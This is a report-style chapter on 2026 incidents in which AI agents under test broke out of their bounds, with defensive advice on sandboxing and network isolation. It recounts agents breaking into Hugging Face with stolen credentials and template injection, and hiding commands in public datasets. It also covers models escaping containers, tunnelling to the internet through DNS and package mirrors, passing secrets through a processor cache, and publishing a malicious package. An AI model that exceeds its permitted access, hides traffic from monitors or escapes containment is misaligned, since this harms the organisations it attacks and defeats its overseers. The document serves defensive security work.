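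The break-in itself began on 11 July, when an agent uploaded a dataset whose settings referred to files on the processing machine. Hugging Face filtered the addresses from which a dataset could load data, but the filter checked only remote addresses, so the machine returned some of its own secrets and source code. Later that day, an agent ran its own commands by exploiting a second weakness in the same loader, a template injection, in which a program treats untrusted text as instructions. Agents in separate test runs copied both techniques.

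From then on the agents relied mostly on credentials. They eventually ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, and sent many of their instructions through a public dataset on Hugging Face so that the traffic looked like ordinary use of the site. One agent used a compromised worker's rights to take over the machine the worker ran on. It then found a credential for a shared connector, a service account that staff tools used to reach several clusters. According to noze, an old provisioning error had put this account in the most privileged group in Kubernetes, so a single stolen credential gave access to several clusters.

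The two companies' accounts differ on what access this credential gave and when. According to Hugging Face's timeline, as noze relates it, the credential gave full administrator rights across several clusters at 22:43 on 11 July. OpenAI puts the event around midnight and describes the access as equivalent to an administrator's but read-only. It says the agent obtained a list of about 54 clusters and similar destinations. The accounts agree on the outcome, which OpenAI describes as the agents going from running code in one worker to administrative and machine-level access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours.

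Over the next day and a half, the agents used a stolen VPN key to join the company's private network, where noze says they could reach 181 devices. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for cloud services and the staff messaging system. They also opened a draft change to a private repository, which triggered the company's automatic build system, and then withdrew the change.

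The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for the answers to their test. According to the company's summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to hold challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that an earlier review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted three partial datasets, all from CyberGym.

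Both main accounts come from companies with a stake in the matter, and noze notes that no outside forensic team has confirmed Hugging Face's. Some independent evidence comes from SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by a threat-intelligence team. It describes 510 of the agents' own files, which the team's monitoring had collected from two public repositories. The files cover less than nine hours from the evening of 11 July. In that time the agents built four separate systems for controlling compromised machines and dozens of families of tools.

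### What held, and how Hugging Face noticed

Some least-privilege limits on access worked. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker of the two models in the attack, got temporary credentials for one production machine. It could read information about that machine and the worker on it, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and for the cluster's stored secrets. On the same platform and in the same few days, the shared connector gave access to several clusters at once, so whether an agent got stuck depended a good deal on which credential it had obtained.

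Modal confirmed that the isolation between its customers held, although the agent had full control inside one customer's container. At Hugging Face, the agents read an internal database but never wrote to it, and network records rule out a bulk copy. Hugging Face's published packages and container images matched their expected fingerprints.

The damage was limited partly because the agents had a small goal, not only because of the controls. The agents had write access to source code, but Hugging Face checked and found no unauthorised changes. An attacker who wanted to plant a back door in software that thousands of developers download would have used that access differently.

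On 16 July, Hugging Face said that an automated system, which uses a language model to sort security signals, had exposed the break-in by connecting those signals. But in its later timeline, the company said that several layers of monitoring had produced signals and the system had not raised their priority as it should have. TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says that the tools connected the signals but then failed to alert the team on call. SANS, a security training organisation, adds that the early probes were individually too minor to trigger escalation.

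The timing made this worse, because 11 July was a Saturday and almost two thirds of the recovered actions took place that weekend. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut network access. One of the company's first repairs was making sure a serious alert reaches a person within minutes "any day of the week".

In terms of the race between *p* and *d*, the weekend was close to a test range without defenders, because an alarm doesn't hinder an attacker if nobody notices it. The agents averaged about 320 recorded actions an hour on the Saturday, so even a one-hour delay in responding would have allowed them about 320 more attempts. A human attacker who tries a handful of things in an hour would gain little from the same delay.

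Still, Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion by itself on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. When OpenAI got in touch about stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

Working out what had happened took more effort. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and according to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after reproducing the encoding. SANS says the records were also full of the agents' monologues and benchmark code that looked like malware. Hugging Face tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and did in hours what it says would normally take days. A developer that plans to investigate with AI therefore needs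 to test a model for this beforehand.

### Does a messy network help the attacker?

People who doubt that range results carry over to real networks often argue that real networks are messier, with broken systems, wrong documentation, and layouts that don't follow the textbook. The July records partly support this. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* (Shivam) portrays the agents as explorers in an unfamiliar system, looking for a new way in whenever one route closed.

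But mess of another kind was what let them through. Each important advance used something that somebody had left lying around:

- Forgotten credentials: 14 users' credentials sat in a public dataset, and a valid VPN key sat on a machine that processed strangers' files.
- Unattended services: the application on Modal accepted anyone's code without a login.
- Excess rights: the shared connector had power over whole clusters when its work needed far less.
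- Configuration drift, the gradual departure of a system's settings from what its owners intended: nobody had corrected the connector's rights since the original mistake.

Even organisations that think hard about security accumulate configuration mistakes. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for them in a staging copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones.

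A broken server or a wrong document only wastes some of an attacker's attempts, while an excess access right can let the attacker take over the network the first time they find it. AI agents can make so many attempts that wasting some matters little. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* compares a person who tests five ways in with an agent that tries five hundred. If each way in has a one in a thousand chance of working, the person succeeds in about 0.5% of campaigns and the agent in about 40%. Security teams that ranked unlikely attacks last were making a reasonable judgement about human attackers, but that judgement is much worse now that attackers can use AI agents.

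An untidy network therefore favours an AI attacker overall, as long as failed attempts carry little risk. Defenders can raise that risk. Hundreds of failures leave traces, though Kaspersky warns that this noise can hide the few actions that matter. SANS recommends using decoys liberally, because agents can't easily tell a fake credential from a real one. The recommendation is plausible but rests largely on one incident, and a range with decoys would be a good way to test it.

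Most commentators stress that the weaknesses were ordinary. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* breaks the attack chain into seven steps and says none would have surprised a security tester in 2015. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says the attacker used familiar techniques and that only its speed and autonomy were new. TechTrenches reports that Hugging Face itself judged that a capable human could have found the same flaws.

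That supports the case for basic hygiene, but a weakness that looks ordinary once found can be hard to spot beforehand. The connector's rights had been wrong for a long time, at a company with a competent security team, and no person had noticed. Elastic, which sells detection software, says its existing rules already cover the behaviour seen at several stages of the attack. That may be true, but Hugging Face had signals too, and more detection rules would not have helped much without someone to answer the alerts.

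### Break-ins with people in charge

People directed the AI in the earlier cases, whereas the July agents had no human operator. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it linked to China and labelled GTG-1002. According to *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, an entry in an online reference work, the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to organise reconnaissance and intrusion against about 30 targets.

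Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting to attack. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude's reports also exaggerated its findings and sometimes included made-up ones, such as login details that did not work or public information described as secret. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

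Eight months later, that obstacle was smaller. OpenAI's agents tested credentials before posting them on the message board, so other agents could build on verified results. The agents still made things up, if SANS is right about the fabricated material in the logs, but an attacker that checks its claims against the real system can still succeed despite making many false ones. The campaigns also differed in ways unrelated to skill. The espionage group had to get around a commercial product's safeguards, whereas OpenAI had removed the safeguards itself.

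In the Mexican breach, a single criminal with no known state backing used two AI platforms against nine government targets over about seven weeks. Such a campaign would previously have required a team, so the case is early evidence that RAND's attacker classes understate what a lone operator with AI agents can do.

Sysdig, a cloud security company, has reported attacks with even less human involvement. On 10 May 2026 it observed an intruder get in through a public programming notebook with a known flaw. Sysdig says an AI agent led the attack from then on. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* recounts how the agent took two cloud credentials from the machine, used them to reach a stored key and copied out a database, all in under an hour. This attack also relied mainly on stolen credentials.

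In July Sysdig announced what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack in the real world, by an agent it named Jadepuffer. A later version targeted trained AI models on company networks. Models are attractive targets because they are expensive to train and their owners may not have backup copies (Fortune, 2026). This danger differs from theft, because controls that stop anyone copying terabytes of weights out of an AI research environment don't stop an intruder from encrypting them in place.

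### From a few cases to a typical company

AISI's range results cover an attacker who already has access to a weakly defended network. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the agents broke into a live network from outside, and its monitoring was working. AI systems can therefore carry out such attacks outside the laboratory too.

Published incidents don't establish how often AI attackers would succeed. Victims and security companies publish the break-ins that somebody detected and thought worth describing. They seldom write up an attack that failed at the login page, and they can't write up one that nobody noticed. OpenAI mentions that its agents also attempted various other intrusions that failed, but it doesn't say how many, so a success rate can't be calculated. Sysdig, Kaspersky, Akamai and Elastic all sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they have no reason to dwell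 on the failures.

Hugging Face is also unusual because its business obliges it to process files from anyone, which gave the agents a way in that most firms don't have. But few firms have a security team that uses language models to sort its alerts, or that could set up an open-weight model during an investigation. A company with a similar way in and worse monitoring might not have noticed the agents until they had finished.

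The attackers were also unusual. Few criminals today could pay for as many agents as OpenAI's tests had launched. These agents also did little to avoid detection and were not trying to destroy anything. A criminal group with a fraction of the computing power might do more harm. Speed alone is not a sign of AI, since Kaspersky points out that some ransomware crews compromise a company within hours without it.

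Better evidence would have to come from both surveys of real systems and more realistic tests. Surveys can show how common a class of weakness is. *Guarding the gates* (McCune and Savla, 2026), for example, examined access rules in more than 65,000 Kubernetes clusters for dangerous rights granted to built-in groups, including the group for users who haven't logged in. But a survey can't show whether an agent would find a weakness and exploit it before anyone reacted. Measuring that requires test networks with defenders, decoys and plausible clutter, and enough runs to tell a 20 percent success rate from a 30 percent one.

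The Hugging Face case is stronger evidence about AI research environments than about ordinary office networks. Like Hugging Face, these environments run untrusted code and data on shared clusters, keep many machine credentials close to that code, and change too fast for anyone to have an accurate picture of them. Their developers should expect an AI attacker that gets a foothold to find their equivalent of the shared connector within hours.

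## Isolating the code that models run

The sandbox is the first limit on what a model under test can reach outside its workspace. The four main kinds of sandbox differ mostly in which kernel handles requests from the model's code.

### Where a command goes

A program that a model runs can do arithmetic on the processor alone, but to open or save a file it has to make a request, called a *system call*, to the kernel. Linux has several hundred system calls, and an attacker who wants to escape a sandbox looks for one that the kernel handles incorrectly.

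In an ordinary container, the request goes straight to the host's kernel. Before the program starts, software called the runtime (usually runc) gives the container its own view of files, processes and the network, removes most administrator powers, and installs a filter that refuses some system calls. The kernel checks the request against these limits and opens the file. An attacker can reach the host through one flaw in the runtime or in the kernel code behind a permitted call. The filter still permits many calls. In Docker, the best-known container software, the standard filter allows 361 unconditionally, according to *AI Code Sandboxes*, a comparison of five sandbox products (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026).

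gVisor, which Google develops, puts a second kernel in between. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that imitates Linux. It intercepts the request to open a file, handles as much as it can itself, and uses a much smaller set of host system calls, 84 in the version that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined. To reach the host, an attacker normally has to take control of the Sentry through a flaw in its code and then find a flaw in the host's kernel that those 84 calls can trigger.

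A microVM has its own complete Linux kernel, the guest kernel, which opens files without involving the host's kernel. The host takes part only when the guest uses a simulated device, such as its disk or network card. A program on the host called the virtual machine monitor handles these requests. The processor keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's. An attacker who gains full control of the guest kernel still needs a flaw in the monitor or in the host's virtualisation code to escape the microVM. Firecracker, a widely used microVM engine, also restricts its monitor to 55 host system calls, so a flaw in the monitor may not be enough.

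A full virtual machine isolates code in the same way but simulates more hardware. This lets it run almost any operating system, but it also gives an attacker more simulated devices in which to find a flaw.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran the same data-analysis job in several engines and counted the kinds of system call that reached the host. The container used 62, gVisor 41 and Firecracker 13. The stronger sandboxes also have costs:

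| Sandbox | Speed | Accelerator access | Convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Close to running with no sandbox | Through the host's driver, which gives an attacker more host code to try | Most software works unchanged |
| gVisor | Slows programs that make many system calls; arithmetic hardly suffers | gVisor has to forward requests to the host's driver | Runs ordinary container images, but programs that need an unsupported call fail |
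| MicroVM | Starts quickly, but each one needs memory for its own kernel | Often missing, because the simulated hardware is minimal | Someone has to maintain the guest kernel |
| Full virtual machine | Slowest to start and heaviest on memory | The operator can assign it a whole accelerator | Runs almost anything, but takes the most work to manage |

These drawbacks follow from the designs. Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured security, not speed, and the slowdown depends heavily on the job. The model under test runs outside the sandbox, so accelerator access matters only when the task involves training or running another model.

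Agent tests also need thousands of fresh sandboxes, so the time spent on slow resets adds up. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes DeltaBox, a design that saves and restores an agent's state in under ten milliseconds by recording only what has changed.

### Can models break out of containers?

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford and AISI, presents SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that tests the weakest of the four designs. The model works in a container inside a virtual machine, and a secret string is stored in a file on the virtual machine. A model that returns the string has escaped the container but is still inside the virtual machine, which has no known vulnerabilities.

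The model gets a command line, usually with administrator rights inside the container. It knows that its goal is to escape, but not which weakness the researchers have planted. The 18 tasks cover three layers:

- Four concern Kubernetes, for example an account that has too many rights.
- Eight concern the container runtime and its settings, for example a container that can send orders to the container engine.
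- Six concern the kernel, and include old memory errors and a container that can see the host's processes.

A security expert rated the difficulty of each task from 1 to 5, and two others broadly agreed. A task rated 1 is an obvious misconfiguration that a professional could exploit in under ten minutes. Tasks rated 5 would take one or two hours.

Nine models attempted each task five times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their attempts. They succeeded 40 percent of the time on tasks rated 3 for difficulty and never on those rated 4 or 5, so they must have succeeded almost every time on the easiest six. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, escaped in 18 percent of its attempts, and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16 percent. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27 percent, but this probably understates its skill, because in 92 percent of its failures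 it stopped before using up its tokens. Many attempts cost about a dollar, so repeating them is cheap.

These results were out of date within two months. The team then tested newer models with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each failed about a third of their 90 attempts. Part of the improvement probably comes from the larger limit, since success in the first round had risen steadily with the number of tokens.

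Mythos Preview failed 14 of its 90 attempts, and in all 14 it had crashed its own sandbox. Other models also crashed their sandboxes, typically with exploits against the kernel or the runtime. On the benchmark, a crash only ends the attempt, but in a research environment it is a useful warning. Developers will miss that warning if their systems restart crashed sandboxes without alerting anyone.

SandboxEscapeBench cannot show whether models would find new flaws in container software, because the researchers planted only known ones. The models did find four unintended escape routes, but all four relied on publicly known weaknesses. Two used default login details that the researchers had left on the virtual machine, and two used old kernel flaws that they hadn't planted. OpenAI's agents, however, found several unknown flaws in the package mirror, so developers shouldn't assume that models are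 limited to published ones.

The scores also don't measure the odds of escape from a real container, because every container in the test had a security flaw and nobody was watching the models. A fully patched container with tight settings would be harder to escape, but the benchmark doesn't show how much harder. It also excludes attempts to break out of the virtual machine, so Mythos Preview's perfect record on containers is little evidence of how it would do against the stronger designs.

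In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which weakness to look for. When tokens were limited, both models did far better with the hint. With more tokens, Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks roughly doubled, while GPT-5's barely changed. Public security notices give attackers much the same hint, which is a reason to install fixes quickly.

### Five products compared

Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. Andronchik and Lokhmakov come fairly close to such a comparison, although they ran no attacks. They installed five products with default settings on one server, probed each from the inside, and studied the public record of flaws and updates up to May 2026.

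| Engine and product | Kind | Risky kernel features within reach, of 14 | Flaws published in two years (those that might allow escape) | Version of the engine in the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| runc, in Daytona | Container | 11 | 4 (4) | Current |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 5 | 3 (0) | Current |
| Firecracker, in E2B (self-hosted) | MicroVM | 7 | 2 (2) | Unchanged for 399 days |
| Cloud Hypervisor, in Arrakis | MicroVM | 12 | 2 (1) | Unchanged for at least 471 days |
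| libkrun, in Microsandbox | MicroVM | 11 | 0 | Current |

The third column counts features that past attacks have used and that code in the sandbox could reach. gVisor has the fewest, but the count probably makes microVMs look worse than they are. In a microVM, most of these features belong to the guest's kernel, so an attacker who exploits one gains control of the guest and still has to escape from it. Arrakis has a more serious problem because it exposes the interface for creating virtual machines to ordinary programs inside the sandbox, which gives an attacker another large piece of code to attack.

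The record of flaws also favours gVisor. All four of runc's flaws could allow an escape, and three of them were of a kind already seen in runc. MicroVMs have flaws too. Both of Firecracker's and the more serious of Cloud Hypervisor's became public in 2026. For two of those three, Andronchik and Lokhmakov describe a dangerous error for which nobody had published a complete attack. They warn against treating libkrun's lack of recorded flaws as a sign of safety, because they found no public programme of automated testing for it and no academic study, so perhaps nobody has looked for flaws.

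These numbers are far smaller than the total for the Linux kernel, which had about 3,500 published flaws in the same two years, or nearly five a day. A container is exposed to every flaw its code can trigger. In a microVM, most of the flaws could affect only the guest kernel, and gVisor prevents the code it runs from reaching most of them.

Patching speed depended much more on the product than on the engine. The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor nearly always released a fix on the day they announced a flaw, and gVisor's developers released their recent fixes between 165 and 458 days before the public notice. But Arrakis had skipped 12 releases of its engine, including one that fixed a possible escape, and E2B's self-hosted version had gone at least 44 days without a fix for another possible escape. Daytona, which uses the weakest design, was up to date. A developer who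 buys a microVM product therefore needs to check which version of the engine it installs.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov give no overall ranking, but only gVisor met their standard for resisting escape without reservations. Their study is an industry preprint that covers one server and no conventional virtual machines. It is stronger evidence for using gVisor than for choosing it over a well-maintained microVM.

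### How configuration undoes isolation

Daytona runs its containers in *privileged* mode, which gives a container most of the host's powers and turns off Docker's standard filter. The setting is fixed in Daytona's code, so customers cannot add several common protections without rewriting that code, even though runc supports all of them.

In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) found similar choices in most of the 12 products they audited, all popular open-source agents that test other people's systems for weaknesses. The team, mainly from the security company Cracken, played the owner of a system under test and tricked each agent into running their code in its own workspace. A hostile model in a research environment starts from about the same position, since it can already run code in its workspace.

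From there they reached the operator's machine in some form in ten of the 12 products. Three of those ten had no sandbox, so the sandbox failed in seven of the nine products that had one. The auditors had turned on every optional protection, so the failures were not caused by users leaving protections off.

One common cause was a path from the sandbox to the program that controls the agent. In one product, the container shared the host's network, so it could reach the control program on the host, which required no login and could run code there. The other main cause was excessive privileges. Some products gave a container access to Docker's control interface, which can be used to start another container with far more privileges. Another product let the sandbox modify a shared folder of the product's own source code, so an intruder could leave code there that ran again after the operator had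 wiped the sandbox.

Marchand and colleagues report that during a hacking exercise in 2024, OpenAI's o1 independently found a misconfigured Docker interface on the machine running the test and used it to read protected files.

The products included some of the extra rights because network scanners and similar tools need low-level access that containers don't normally have. AI developers have the same need when they test models for hacking skill, so researchers most want to loosen the sandbox for the tests most likely to produce an escape attempt. A virtual machine largely removes this conflict because the model can have full administrator rights and low-level network access inside the guest, where those rights apply to the guest's kernel and simulated hardware.

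Filtering the model's commands is a poor substitute for isolation. Seven of the 12 products had such filters, and Pasquini and colleagues bypassed all of them, because the filters checked the commands the model proposed, not what the sandbox then did. Rashidi describes a project, ShellSieve, that tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public code. Between 69 and 99 percent of the lists failed, depending on the type of bypass.

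*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four personal-assistant agents, including one designed for security. All four enforced file-access limits with the same privileges as the code that processed untrusted input, so an attacker who took over that code could turn the limits off. The paper concludes that using these agents securely takes detailed knowledge and careful configuration.

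Open-source tools aren't representative of what large AI developers run, and a specialist team would probably avoid the crudest of these mistakes. But even at a large developer, a single setting chosen for convenience can remove the protection a sandbox provides.

### What a baseline should require

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose guidance Marchand and colleagues cite, doesn't regard an ordinary container as a strong boundary by itself. It recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary rights. For AI research, a workable rule is that no model should choose and run its own commands in a plain container on a shared host. gVisor is a reasonable choice for routine coding tasks that need no special rights. A virtual machine should be compulsory in three cases:

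- The developer has switched off the model's safeguards or is measuring its skill at attacking software.
- The task needs administrator powers over a kernel, low-level network access or its own accelerator.
- The model is clearly more capable than those the developer has already tested in the same kind of sandbox.

A microVM is enough for most of these jobs. Full virtual machines are for tasks that need an accelerator or an unusual operating system.

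The flaws of 2026 show that virtual machines can also fail to contain the code they run. Hosts that run dangerous tests should therefore do nothing else and hold no model weights or credentials for other systems. A model that escapes would then control a machine with little on it, though that machine's network access still needs separate limits.

A deadline for patching is harder to justify from evidence, because neither SandboxEscapeBench nor the comparison of engines tests one. Monthly maintenance is clearly too slow, because models can exploit known flaws cheaply, as OpenAI's agents did with the kernel flaw on 19 July. But no developer can treat five kernel flaws a day as emergencies. A practical compromise is to prioritise flaws that code in the sandbox could trigger and that might allow an escape. Until the fix for such a flaw is installed, the host should take no new high-risk jobs,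 and the operator should stop the jobs already running. A sensible target is to install the fix within a day. Other fixes can wait for a weekly rebuild.

This is easier when the sandboxes run on separate, cheap machines without accelerators, because the operator can rebuild those machines one group at a time while the expensive cluster stays up. The same deadline should cover the guest kernel, the runtime and the virtual machine engine. Operators should follow new releases as well as security notices, since gVisor's notices came months after its fixes.

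Some things should never be available inside a sandbox that runs a model's code:

- the control interface of the container engine, the virtual machine software or the cluster
- the host's network, its list of processes or its interface for creating virtual machines
- any folder on the host that the sandbox can change and from which another program later loads code or settings
- home directories and other places where people keep keys
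- privileged mode, for any container that runs directly on the host's kernel

Researchers still need to move files in and out, so they can copy the inputs in before the job starts and collect the results afterwards, treating the results as untrusted. The scheduler should reject any job that requests something on the prohibited list, because a written policy won't stop a researcher in a hurry from reusing an old configuration file.

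## Closing direct and indirect routes to the internet

Code in a sound sandbox can still send network traffic, and the network's rules determine where that traffic can go. When developers say that a test has "no internet access", they often mean only that a firewall blocks connections from the sandbox to outside addresses. OpenAI's firewall blocked such a connection on 9 July, but its agents still reached the internet through the package mirror. A sandbox has no internet access only if no system it can contact will forward its traffic to the internet, directly or through other systems.

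### Two steps to the internet

Engineers can check whether a workload has internet access by drawing the network as a directed graph. Each system is a point, and an arrow runs from one system to another if the first can open a connection to the second. The workload has no internet access if no chain of arrows leads from it to the internet.

Suppose a firewall blocks a test workload from the internet but lets it contact four internal services:

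| Service | What the workload uses it for | Can the service contact the internet? |
|---|---|---|
| Package store | Installing software | Yes, to fetch packages it lacks |
| Name resolver | Finding the addresses of other machines | Yes, to look up names it doesn't know |
| Log collector | Recording what happened | Yes, to update an outside company's dashboard |
| Results storage | Saving its output | No |

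When a workload requests a package that the package store doesn't have, the store requests it from a public site and returns what it receives. A workload with no internet connection can therefore cause outbound traffic and receive an answer from outside. If the store works as intended, this route is limited because the store determines which sites it contacts. But a workload that tricks the store or takes it over gains all the store's internet access, as happened at OpenAI.

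A computer can do the same check for a network too large to draw. Let *M* be a grid with a row and a column for each system, containing 1 where the row's system can contact the column's and 0 elsewhere. In the example, the entry for workload to internet is 0 in *M* because there is no direct route, and 3 in *M*² because there are three two-step routes. Each higher power of *M* gives the number of longer routes.

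A check for routes to the internet is only as complete as its list of connections, and some connections don't appear on any network diagram. When OpenAI set its own agents to attack its research environment in the autumn, two of them exchanged secrets through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti*, one agent changed which data was in the cache, and the other read the message by timing how long the data took to load. They used no shared file or network connection. A workload that is allowed to browse the web should therefore not run on the same machine as one that isn't.

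OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which network controls should prevent a single compromised workload or supporting service from opening access to the internet or other internal networks. An agent would therefore have to defeat at least two barriers on every route in the graph.

Adding a second barrier to each route to the internet helps much more against an agent that rarely defeats a barrier than against one that usually does. Suppose ten services each offer a route out, and an agent has a 10 percent chance of getting through any one of them. The chance that it gets through at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Adding a second, independent barrier of equal strength to each route cuts that to about 10 percent. But if the agent has a 90 percent chance of defeating each barrier, it still has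 an 81 percent chance of getting through any one route with two barriers, and is almost certain to get through at least one of the ten.

OpenAI's experience looks more like the second case. After the Hugging Face breach, it reduced the connections models might use to reach the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI's attacking agents then found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services" that gave them limited internet access. But OpenAI's summary on the social network X, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces, says the agents found no route they could easily exploit while hiding from OpenAI's monitors. Both statements can be true if the routes were narrow, difficult or easy to notice, but the second relies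 on the monitors working. Removing a service's internet connection is safer than adding another barrier in front of it.

### Where the usual controls break

A firewall should start from *default denial*, refusing every connection not specifically allowed. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an opinion article by a manager at the security company Forescout, recommends this and advises organisations to assume that a capable agent will find every reachable path that helps it. Default denial covers only traffic that passes through the firewall, and each exception may become a route out. Exceptions also accumulate, because people notice when a job fails for lack of one but don't complain about those no longer needed.

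A list of approved destinations narrows the exceptions, but it works badly when an approved site lets visitors publish, store or forward things. GitHub, for example, is a common source of software tools, but anyone with an account can also post messages and propose code there. Link-shortening services, which redirect visitors to another address, create a similar problem. According to a 2026 report in the Malayalam newspaper Madhyamam, Anthropic's Claude models used them to get around technical restrictions during tests. The list should therefore specify what a workload may do at each site, such as download but not upload, and a relay that can inspect the requests has to enforce those limits. Even then, the text of a download request can carry a little information out.

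With an offline package copy, a separate system downloads approved packages and delivers them to the store, which cannot contact anything outside. Making the copy read-only for workloads also stops them from leaving notes for each other, as OpenAI's agents did, even in folder names. If a workload's request for a missing package automatically triggers a download, the workload again has an indirect route to the internet. A person or a fixed schedule should determine what the system downloads, which means researchers will sometimes have to wait for packages.

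Cached web content applies the same idea to browsing. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* describes an "offline world", OpenAI's name for a large indexed collection of stored web content that its models can use without affecting outside systems. TecnoAndroid says it includes a search index, copies of web pages and a message board, so agents can learn to search, use applications and work together. The cache has to report a missing page as missing, because fetching it from the live web would make the cache a relay, like the web cache that OpenAI's agents misused in May.

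Developers should enforce these limits both at the sandbox and at the edge of the cluster. TecnoAndroid reports that in OpenAI's autumn exercise, agents told to escape their microVMs did so through a chain of flaws. Firewall rules inside a machine are useless once an agent controls that machine, but rules enforced elsewhere can still work, as OpenAI's did on 9 July. Two layers give much less protection if one administrator account controls both or if engineers generate both from the same settings file, because one stolen credential or typing error can then open both.

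Workloads must also be unable to change their own boundaries. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents had enough control over a cluster to create new paths into it from the internet. No workload or shared service should be able to use an account that can change firewall rules, cluster settings or lists of destinations. Developers can still break this rule by accident if they let an automatic deployment system apply settings from a folder that a workload can edit. The deployment system should recalculate the graph before every change and reject any change that creates a route from a restricted workload to the internet.

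### The name lookup of 20 September

Computers connect to each other using numerical addresses, so a program that has only a name must first get the address from a *resolver*, part of the domain name system (DNS). A resolver that doesn't have the answer normally queries other servers, and the query may end up at a server that the name's owner controls. Both the query and the answer contain text that can carry data, so a network that blocks all web traffic but still forwards name lookups has a slow two-way connection to the outside.

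On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training found an indirect route to the internet, although OpenAI had already removed live internet access from frontier training and moved its models to an offline environment. The model exploited a misconfigured resolver to contact an outside chatbot through DNS queries, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A second model monitoring the training run detected it. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October.

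The access was limited, and OpenAI has not reported any damage comparable to the July breach. But one wrong setting in the resolver was enough to allow it, a month after OpenAI had published its rule that one compromised service should not open a route to the internet. OpenAI had said in August that it was still putting the new requirements in place, so it may not have reached the resolver yet. Patching would not have prevented the access, because the problem was in the settings.

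The usual remedy is to filter DNS lookups so that the resolver forwards only approved names. A simpler option for workloads with no permitted outside destinations is a resolver that knows only internal names and cannot forward queries. An engineer can test the setup by running a harmless program in an ordinary sandbox to look up a domain the developer owns, then checking whether the query reached that domain's name server. This test should run continuously because a correct setting can become wrong within days.

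### Checking what comes in

Closing the routes out to the internet does not make incoming software safe. In July, an agent got OpenAI's mirror to store the agent's own content under the name of a trusted container image. A name is a poor way to identify software because whoever controls the store can attach that name to something else.

A *cryptographic hash* is a better identifier. It is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different fingerprint. If a cluster requests an image by its fingerprint and recalculates the fingerprint on arrival, it will refuse a substitute. The approved fingerprints have to be kept where the package store cannot change them, or an intruder in the store could replace both the image and its fingerprint.

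A *digital signature* adds proof that the holder of a particular secret key approved the file. The machine that distributes packages should not hold that key, since an intruder who takes over the machine could then sign anything. Both checks have to run on the machine that will use the software, because checks run by the package store offer no protection once an agent controls the store.

Neither check shows whether the original software was safe. If an attacker gets malicious code into a public project, the next official release will still have a valid fingerprint and signature. Models have tried to do this. In one of the Anthropic incidents of 2026, the Claude model Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems ran it, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity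 tests* (July 2026).

New releases should wait in quarantine while the developer scans them and tests them in a sandbox with no network. Waiting gives other people time to notice a malicious release, but it conflicts with the need to install security fixes within a day. A developer can resolve most of this conflict by giving urgent fixes a fast human review and making everything else wait a week or two. Attackers will target the fast review, so it should be limited to fixes for flaws that the developer is exposed to.

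### Tests with the internet left open

OpenAI's agents had to find a route to the internet, but in several other cases in 2026 the models already had access, either by mistake or because the testers intended it.

Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models reached the public internet during cybersecurity evaluations and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. TechRadar explains that in some of the year's incidents, configuration errors left routes open while the models had been told that they were working inside a simulation. Testers who make this mistake can remove one of the model's reasons for restraint, because a model that has learned not to attack real companies may still attack one it takes to be fake.

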